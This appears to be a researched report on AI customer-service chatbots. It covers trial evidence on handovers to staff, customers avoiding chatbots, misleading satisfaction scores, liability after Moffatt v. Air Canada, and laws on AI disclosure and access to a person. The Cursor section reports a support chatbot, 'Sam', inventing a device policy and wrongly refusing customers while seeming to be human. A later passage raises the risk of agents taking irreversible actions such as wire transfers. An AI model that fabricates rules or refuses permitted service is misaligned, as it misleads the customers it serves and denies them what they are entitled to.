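| The AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | no clear change | −0.858 |
| The system called a worker because the request was beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change | no clear change |
| The worker stepped in without a prompt | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| The system called a worker because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.928 |

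About two-thirds of the fall in ratings came from chats that the AI agent finished alone, which would count as successes in a containment rate. Customers came back no more often than usual, so Wang and colleagues suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated. But customers who give up don't come back either, so the low ratings could partly reflect unsolved problems.

Human staff did not resolve every issue in this trial. Overall, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue, and staff had handled nearly all of those chats. Some of those customers may only have wanted an update, but a comparison that assumes staff solve every problem would overstate how well they perform.

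Workers who supervised the AI agent switched away less often from their other chats, which were not open to AI, and customers' ratings of those chats rose by 0.091 points. The gain was small, but there were about 16 times as many of these chats as chats open to AI. Across all chats, Wang and colleagues found no significant change in ratings.

### When a person arrives too late

When workers took over from the AI agent because a customer was frustrated, they put in less effort than in other handovers. They replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages, asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw little chance of rescuing these chats, which had usually gone on for some time before the system flagged them. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and got better results.

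That makes a good case for early handovers, but Alibaba didn't randomise their timing, so workers may have stepped in where they expected to succeed. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with one that was similar on 12 characteristics, but many customers in the matched chats had presumably never become frustrated. The damage done by a late handover is therefore probably smaller than the drop of 0.928 points.

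Better evidence that a person can't always undo a bad start with an AI comes from a very different setting, debt collection. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that phones people who have missed a payment. The lender randomly chose some borrowers to get calls from an AI for the first few days and then from people, while others got calls only from people. By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers had. Human callers closed most of that gap within weeks, but borrowers who had started with the AI were still one or two percentage points more likely to be late on each of the next 12 monthly payments.

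A borrower avoiding a debt has different aims from a customer who wants help, and collecting less from a borrower isn't worse service. The size of the effect therefore can't carry over to customer service, but a company that relies on staff to fix a chatbot's failures has reason to worry that some of the effect lasts.

### Avoiding a chatbot that would save time

Many companies put a chatbot in front of their staff and offer customers a choice between trying it and queuing for a person. Suppose a conversation with the chatbot takes *t* minutes and solves the problem with probability *p*, and reaching and talking to a person takes *T* minutes. A customer who tries the chatbot first can expect to spend

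t + (1 − p) × T

minutes, because a failure means joining the queue after all. The chatbot saves time on average if *p* is greater than *t* divided by *T*. With a four-minute chatbot and 16 minutes for a person, it only has to solve a quarter of problems.

In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) tested whether people choose this way. Participants in online experiments made 33 choices between the two routes, with different waits and success rates, and then had to sit through three of their choices in real time before they were paid. In each set of 11 choices, someone who only wanted to save time would take the chatbot route five or six times.

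Participants chose the two-stage route less often, even when Kagan and colleagues removed the words "chatbot" and "live agent" and all uncertainty about the waits. They chose it about 4.4 times in 11 in that version, so they evidently disliked being passed from one stage to another. They chose it even less often when they did not know whether they would need the second stage. Kagan and colleagues call the combination of these two dislikes "gatekeeper aversion".

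Dislike of software played a smaller part. When a chatbot and a person performed equally well, almost exactly half of participants chose each. Labelling the two-stage route as a chatbot reduced its use only when the waits were longer. Even those longer waits averaged only 80 seconds in total, so the experiments can't show how people behave when they expect to be on hold for half an hour.

Two changes increased chatbot use in the experiments. Showing the average total time for each route raised it by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer, but had little effect when they were short. Having the chatbot say when it couldn't help, instead of always offering an answer, raised use by five to ten points in many of the choices with short waits, but made no clear difference when waits were long.

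Kagan and colleagues also modelled a priority queue, in which customers the chatbot couldn't help wait 10% less than those who went straight to a person. They estimated that it could cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7% in a moderately busy system, more than either of the other remedies. The saving comes from more people trying the chatbot. The estimate is based on choices in the experiments, and no company has yet shown the saving in practice.

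How customers are transferred also matters. In a separate survey, Dada and colleagues found that customers preferred an employee who passed on the details of their problem before leaving the call, even if this meant a longer wait. Chatbots typically send customers to the next queue, where they have to explain the problem again.

Avoiding a chatbot can also be reasonable. Kagan and colleagues asked 400 people to recall a recent contact with customer service. Chatbots had solved the problem for 34% to 42% of their users, while human agents had solved it for 79% to 87% of theirs. A customer who expects the chatbot to fail three times in five, and doesn't know how long the queue is, may well be right to go straight to a person.

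Opinion surveys give similar results, though sellers pay for many of them. Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer service, commissioned a survey of 1,001 US adults. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half had tried to get round a chatbot, and that 43.9% of those who tried had shouted "human" or "person" at it. That would be roughly a quarter of all respondents, although the article's summary says "most Americans" shouted. More than half of respondents would give an automated system only three minutes before walking away.

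The most common top complaint was a bot that doesn't understand (25.9%), ahead of long hold times (22.8%), though in a sample of this size the order could be due to chance. Only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests, but 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa has an interest in the message that customers hate bad bots and would welcome a good one. The 85% figure also comes from a hypothetical question, and few people would turn down a service that nearly always works.

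### How satisfaction scores mislead

Companies usually judge their chatbots by asking customers to rate the conversation when it ends, but most customers don't. In Wang and colleagues' trial at Alibaba, customers rated 17% of chats. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports about 390,000 ratings from 2.56 million chats, or 15%, in an earlier Alibaba trial of an AI assistant for staff. Tannenbaum had about 9,600 ratings from 93,000 conversations, or 10%, so the almost identical scores for Javo (4.42) and the human staff (4.43) are based on only about one conversation in ten.

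Customers who gave up are especially likely to be missing from the ratings, because many close the window before the question appears. In the earlier example of 10,000 conversations, 1,500 customers gave up. If they would give a rating of 1 out of 5 and the other 8,500 would give an average of 4, the average across all 10,000 would be 3.55. A company that collected ratings only from customers who stayed to the end would report 4.

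Satisfaction scores also depend on which requests go to the chatbot and which go to staff. Suppose 100 customers contact a shop, and each would give the same rating whether a chatbot or a person helped. The 40 asking where an order is would give 5, the 40 returning something would give 4, and the 20 disputing a charge would give 2. If the chatbot handles only the order questions, its average rating is 5 and the staff's is about 3.3. If it handles the returns as well, its average falls to 4.5 and the staff's falls to 2, even though every customer gives the same rating as before.

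| | Chatbot's score | Staff's score | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot handles orders only | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot handles orders and returns | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Both scores fall, although every customer is as satisfied as before. Returns were harder than the chatbot's usual work but easier than the staff's, so moving them to the chatbot lowers both averages. If the shop moved them back, both scores would rise, and a manager could report this as an improvement. The staff's score would be lowest once the chatbot had taken all their easy work, which matters if their bonuses depend on ratings.

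A company can avoid this by comparing ratings for the same kind of request, as Wang and colleagues did. The recall survey by Kagan and colleagues did not compare ratings this way. Its participants gave live agents 3.1 out of 5 and chatbots 2.2, but they may have taken different problems to each, and people probably remember an infuriating chatbot better than one that confirmed a delivery date.

### Whose time does a chatbot save?

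The company's saving per contact was *a* × *h* − *b*, where *a* was the share of contacts that needed no person. A customer's average saving in time has the same form,

p × T − t,

but *p* counts only solved problems. In the running example, *a* is 60% after return visits and *p* is 45%. The difference is the 1,500 customers who gave up. They reduce the company's costs, and all they get for their time is the same problem they started with.

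Suppose again that each chatbot conversation takes four minutes, and that reaching and talking to a person takes 16, including ten minutes of waiting. The 4,500 customers whose problems the chatbot solves save 12 minutes each, or 900 hours. The other 5,500 lose four minutes each, or about 367 hours. Customers as a group save about 533 hours a month, although more than half of them lose time.

If the wait for a person is only one minute, the same chatbot takes up about 142 more hours of customers' time a month than it saves. This can happen when a company puts a chatbot in front of a service that was already quick. A company can also make the chatbot look useful by cutting staff until the queue is long, but customers then save only waiting time that the cuts created.

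If customers have to explain their problem again after the chatbot hands them over to a person, they also lose as much time as the staff do, which is 200 hours a month in the example. Customers spend further time looking for a way to reach a person, and neither the company's wage bill nor its average call length includes that time.

The gains can be much larger when no human agent is available. At two in the morning, *T* may be seven hours, so even a chatbot that solves one problem in ten saves time on average. Chatbots also respond faster during the day. In the survey by Kagan and colleagues, 77% to 79% of chatbot users waited less than a minute for a first response, compared with 24% to 33% of those who contacted a person.

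Customers can also gain by getting help in their own language. The retailer studied by Fang and colleagues sells in more than 100 countries and supports around 20 languages, but many of its customers get help from staff in the Philippines who work in English. Agents who speak each market's language would cost about three times as much. When the retailer gave its Filipino agents live AI translation, satisfaction among customers who don't speak English rose by 5.2%, according to its analysts. The translation tool assisted staff, but the pre-sale chatbot answered in every language without staff.

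### Who fares worst

People with unusual problems have the most to lose, because for them *p* may be close to zero. They lose the four minutes every time, and they often can't tell in advance that the chatbot has no procedure for their case. An average resolution rate doesn't show this, even though these customers, such as those disputing a charge, probably have more money at stake than those asking about opening hours.

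Fang and colleagues found that newer and less active shoppers gained more from the retailer's AI tools than regular customers did, perhaps because the regulars already knew how to find what they wanted.

The evidence on older customers is mixed. When a large telecoms company replaced its telephone menus with a voice AI, complaints fell, and fell further among older customers. Speaking a request may be easier than remembering which number to press. But the comparison was with a menu, so older customers who used to reach a person directly could still be worse off. Complaints and requests for a person also rose when the system failed to recognise what callers said. Such failures are a particular risk for people whose speech differs from the kind the software is built to handle, like the speakers of African American Vernacular English for whom GPT-4o completed fewer tasks.

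How well disabled customers are served depends largely on the channel. A deaf customer may find a written chatbot far easier than a phone call, while someone with a speech impairment may be unable to use a voice system. A chat can time out on a customer who types slowly, and the company may then count the conversation as resolved. Experiments that report only an average effect can't show how these customers fare. If a company closes its phone line because the average customer is satisfied with the chatbot, it may remove the only channel some customers can use.

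## Who is responsible when a chatbot gets it wrong?

The company that runs a chatbot is usually responsible for what it tells customers, as it is for the rest of its website. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024 in a case about an airline's refund rules, though its decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. AI agents raise harder questions, because a mistake such as wrongly closing an account does harm at once. Since August 2026, EU law has required most AI customer service chatbots to make clear that they are not people. Spain, Brazil and California have adopted rules that let customers insist on dealing with a person.

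### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website the same day. The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the same message linked to a page stating that Air Canada doesn't accept such requests after travel.

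Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for 794.98 and 845.38 Canadian dollars, and applied for the reduced fare the day before the return flight. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. That often-quoted claim is his summary of the airline's argument, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

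Moffatt had no lawyer and didn't name a legal ground. Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts:

1. **The company owed the customer a duty of care.** Air Canada did, because it was selling Moffatt a service.
2. **It made a false or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy page.
3. **It was careless.** Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and couldn't say why the policy page deserved more trust.
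4. **The customer reasonably relied on the statement.** Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.
5. **The customer lost money as a result.** Moffatt paid full fare, and Rivers accepted that they would not otherwise have flown at such short notice.

The airline also pointed to its contract terms but didn't supply the relevant part, so Rivers never decided whether those terms could have protected it. A company that does supply its terms could still try that defence.

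The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The damages should have been $670.88 on the tribunal's own figures, because it understated what Moffatt had paid by $10 and overstated the reduced cost of the first flight by $10.

The reasoning behind the award is also thin. Damages are supposed to put customers in the position they would have been in without the false statement. If Moffatt wouldn't have flown at full fare, that position is no flights and no bill, but the award gave Moffatt the price the chatbot promised. The award would make more sense if Moffatt, given the right information, would have asked for the lower fare before travelling. Rivers didn't discuss that possibility.

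### How far the ruling reaches

The order binds Air Canada, and Moffatt could enforce it through the provincial court. Judges in other cases are free to ignore it. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a superficial analysis in a message to a mailing list of lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Still, a seller's duty to take care over what it tells customers is an ordinary legal rule, so other courts could easily reach the same result.

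Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That may overstate how new the ruling was. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but the conversation took place in the month ChatGPT came out, so the misleading answer was most likely prewritten text that nobody had checked against the policy page.

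That matters for the third part of the test. It is easy to call a company careless if an employee wrote down the wrong rule, but if a language model invents a rule despite having the right documents, the company can argue that it tested the system thoroughly and that no testing catches everything. *Moffatt* doesn't settle whether that is reasonable care. The argument might not help much anyway, since claims under contract or consumer law often don't depend on carelessness.

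### The policy that Cursor's chatbot invented

In April 2025, users of Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam" saying that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by eWeek. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sam was an AI chatbot and that there was no such policy. The company was investigating a bug.

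Several users said on Reddit that they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the answer there three hours after the first post, and co-founder Michael Truell later apologised.

Few of these customers would have had much to sue for. Someone who had bought a second subscription because of Sam's email could have claimed the cost, but most had lost only time and patience.

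A false refusal like this one is also harder to discover than a false promise. Moffatt found out the chatbot was wrong when Air Canada wouldn't pay. A customer who is told that the rules forbid something usually has no reason to doubt it and leaves, and many sellers' software would count that conversation as resolved. Cursor's mistake became known because its customers are programmers who discuss such problems in public. Court cases will therefore tend to involve chatbots that promised too much, even if chatbots wrongly refuse just as many people.

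### Company, supplier and customer

The customer's claim is normally against the company, which made the sale and chose to use a chatbot. Whether the company can recover the money from the chatbot's supplier depends on their contract. The company has a weak case if the chatbot repeated an outdated help page, because that error was the company's own, and a better one if the chatbot had the right page but made something up. But software contracts commonly cap what the supplier owes, often at roughly the fees the client has paid, so a company that pays $0.99 per resolution may not get much back.

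To hold a company responsible, a customer must have reasonably relied on what its chatbot said. Someone who already knows the real rule, or who coaxes a chatbot into offering a car for a dollar, would struggle to show that. Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers about an AI tool's limits. A warning may help, but a company that sends people to its chatbot instead of its staff is in a weak position to argue that they shouldn't have believed it.

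Moffatt's award, with interest and fees, was worth about 600 US dollars. In the example of 10,000 conversations a month, the company saves $21,000 after allowing for return visits, so 35 such payments, or one in about every 290 conversations, would cancel the saving. Errors were far more common than that in the bank trial by Stoianov and colleagues, but most errors cost the customer nothing, and very few customers would pursue a claim.

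### When the chatbot can act

An AI agent that cancels the wrong flight does harm immediately, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if the customer acts on it. The customer can claim that the company broke its contract without showing that they believed anything the agent said, and in common-law countries they don't usually have to prove carelessness either. The dispute is then more likely to be about whether the customer asked for the cancellation.

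Giving a chatbot the power to pay refunds also changes what happens when it makes a mistake in the customer's favour. If Air Canada's chatbot had had that power, Moffatt would have received the money in November 2022, and the airline might not have noticed until it checked its accounts. It could have tried to reclaim the payment, but few companies would want to pursue a bereaved customer for a few hundred dollars.

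Some actions can't be undone. Goldman's examples include a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return. Amr Awadallah, whose company sells tools against AI errors, told Goldman that businesses are "extremely worried" about a single invented answer combined with a destructive action. He stands to gain from that worry, but it is consistent with the AI agents' weak results on the banking test.

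The most useful limits on an agent therefore depend on how much money is involved and whether the company can reverse the action. An agent might refund up to $50 by itself and freeze a card, but need an employee's approval to close an account. The payment system should enforce the $50 limit, because a language model can misread an instruction. Promises need a similar safeguard. If Air Canada's chatbot and its policy page had used the same text, they couldn't have contradicted each other.

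Good records would also have helped the airline. It offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline's case. A company needs to keep a record of the conversation, the version of the policy in force that day, and a log of what the agent did and what the customer agreed to.

The Cursor case shows why employees who review conversations should check the chatbot's refusals as closely as its promises. When they find an error, they also need to look for other customers who got the same answer. An Air Canada employee told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, which would help future passengers but not those who had already been misinformed.

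Escalating a complaint to an employee helps only if that employee can fix the problem. Moffatt exchanged emails with employees for months and got one to admit the mistake, but still had to go to a tribunal.

### Telling customers that they are talking to a machine

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required interactive AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed other parts of the Act, but according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026), it postponed only certain duties in Article 50. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gave suppliers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. That deadline, which has also passed, did not affect the duty to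 tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot.

The European Commission's guidelines (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, though the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on its meaning. The duty falls on the "provider", which for a rented chatbot is normally the supplier. So if a shop's chatbot passes for a person, the supplier may have broken the AI Act. The shop is responsible for any wrong information under consumer and contract law, and may also be breaking the EU's separate rules on misleading customers.

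Suppliers don't have to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if this is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". It doesn't cover helpdesk chatbots whose replies customers may mistake for a person's. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, although the Commission expects reminders in areas such as insurance, financial advice and complaints. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant", and an email signed "Sam" with no AI label would clearly fail. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting.

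The duty doesn't cover everything that customers might call a chatbot. It excludes simple rule-based replies, because they aren't AI. It also excludes tools that help employees write to customers, as long as a person properly reviews the text and sends it. A company can't avoid the duty just by giving staff the option to step in.

American rules vary by state and are mostly narrower than the EU's. California passed a law in 2018 against using a bot to deceive people about its identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it leaves out most after-sales service. Utah's 2024 law requires businesses to disclose AI when a customer asks. Maine's 2025 law is closer to the EU's and covers chatbots that a reasonable consumer could mistake for a person. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* reports that Texas may follow with House Bill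 914, which is only a proposal.

### The right to reach a person

A customer may know that Sam is a machine and still be unable to reach a person. The table shows the main rules and proposals on access to a person as of 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What customers can ask for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Sellers of financial services at a distance | A person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards | Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026 |
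| Brazil, Decree 13,135 | Regulated sectors such as telecoms, banks and airlines | A person in the daytime, seven days a week; by phone, 80% of requests answered within 20 seconds and the rest within five minutes | In force since November 2026 |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Basic services such as energy and transport, and large companies in other sectors | A person at any point in the conversation, with a three-minute target in most sectors | In force, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
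| California | Probably only large companies | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Passed; applies from 1 January 2027 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Companies with call centres that serve US customers | Transfer to a person in the United States | Proposal, introduced in the Senate in July 2025 |

The US bill would also make companies disclose at the start of a call that they are using AI. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

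The source for California's time limits is Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica. The law probably began as Assembly Bill 1609. In July, MATR's *Proposed Calif. law prioritizes human customer service agents over AI* (2026) said the bill covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but legislators may have changed that threshold since.

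Spain's law, published in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025), is the most detailed. It forbids companies to offer only automated service and makes them prove that they have complied. A customer unhappy with an employee's help can ask for a supervisor. The binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. KPMG (2026) and Salvador (2026), in *Cuenta atrás para adaptarse a la Ley de Servicios de Atención*, both give the deadline as 28 December 2026. Separate rules for banks and insurers also guarantee access to a person but set no three-minute target.

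That target is ambiguous because it requires companies to attend to 95% of requests for a person "on average" in under three minutes. Suppose 100 customers ask for a person, and the company answers 76 of them after one minute, 19 after ten minutes and the last five much later. The first 95 wait 2.8 minutes on average, so the company could argue that it has met the target, although almost a quarter of the customers waited ten minutes or more.

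Outside finance, Spanish companies must also have their service measurements audited and publish the results, in most cases every year. They must not send a satisfaction survey until they have resolved the customer's problem, so Spanish ratings could be more informative than the usual end-of-chat scores.

### Is a right to a human worth the cost?

The case for a right to reach a person is strongest for people with unusual problems. Chatbots fail them most often, and they can't avoid this by shopping around, since they rarely know how good a company's service is until they need it. The consumer protection office in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais regularly gets complaints from people who got no solution from a company's AI tool and couldn't reach an employee, according to People's Daily's *Decreto en Brasil obliga a empresas a prestar atención personalizada* (2026). The CFPB's 2023 review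 of American bank chatbots describes the same problem as "doom loops." A right to a person would also stop companies from raising their containment rates by hiding the option to reach an employee.

It costs money, though. John Anthony von Christian, who heads Brazil's teleservices association, estimated that companies in the regulated sectors would need 80,000 to 100,000 more service staff, an increase of 20% to 25%. That implies a present workforce of about 400,000. The estimate may be high, because call centre firms stand to gain from the extra work. In the example of 10,000 conversations, raising staff costs by that much would still leave a saving of 25% to 27% per contact, down from 35%. A company with a smaller saving might raise its prices or give up the chatbot.

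If companies don't hire, the queue grows quickly. In the simplest queueing model, with one employee, the average wait is

ρ / (1 − ρ) × *s*,

where ρ is the share of the time that the employee is busy and *s* is the average length of a call. With six-minute calls and an employee who is busy 80% of the time, callers wait 24 minutes. If an eighth more people ask for a person, the employee is busy 90% of the time and the wait rises to 54 minutes. Larger teams have much shorter waits, but theirs also climb steeply as they approach full capacity. Many of the extra callers would be people who avoid chatbots even for simple questions, and they would delay those whose problems only a person can solve.

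Time limits like Brazil's prevent this by forcing companies to hire, which is expensive because answering most calls within 20 seconds means paying people to be free at the busiest hour. California's rule should cost much less, because companies can move some conversations to a quieter time. A call the next day is good enough for a billing question, but not for someone whose bank card has just been stolen. Brazil's decree separately requires immediate help from a person, at any hour, when the customer faces a serious risk. Combining California's slower standard for ordinary requests with Brazil's rule for emergencies would probably protect the customers who most need a person, at a lower cost than a 20-second target for everyone.
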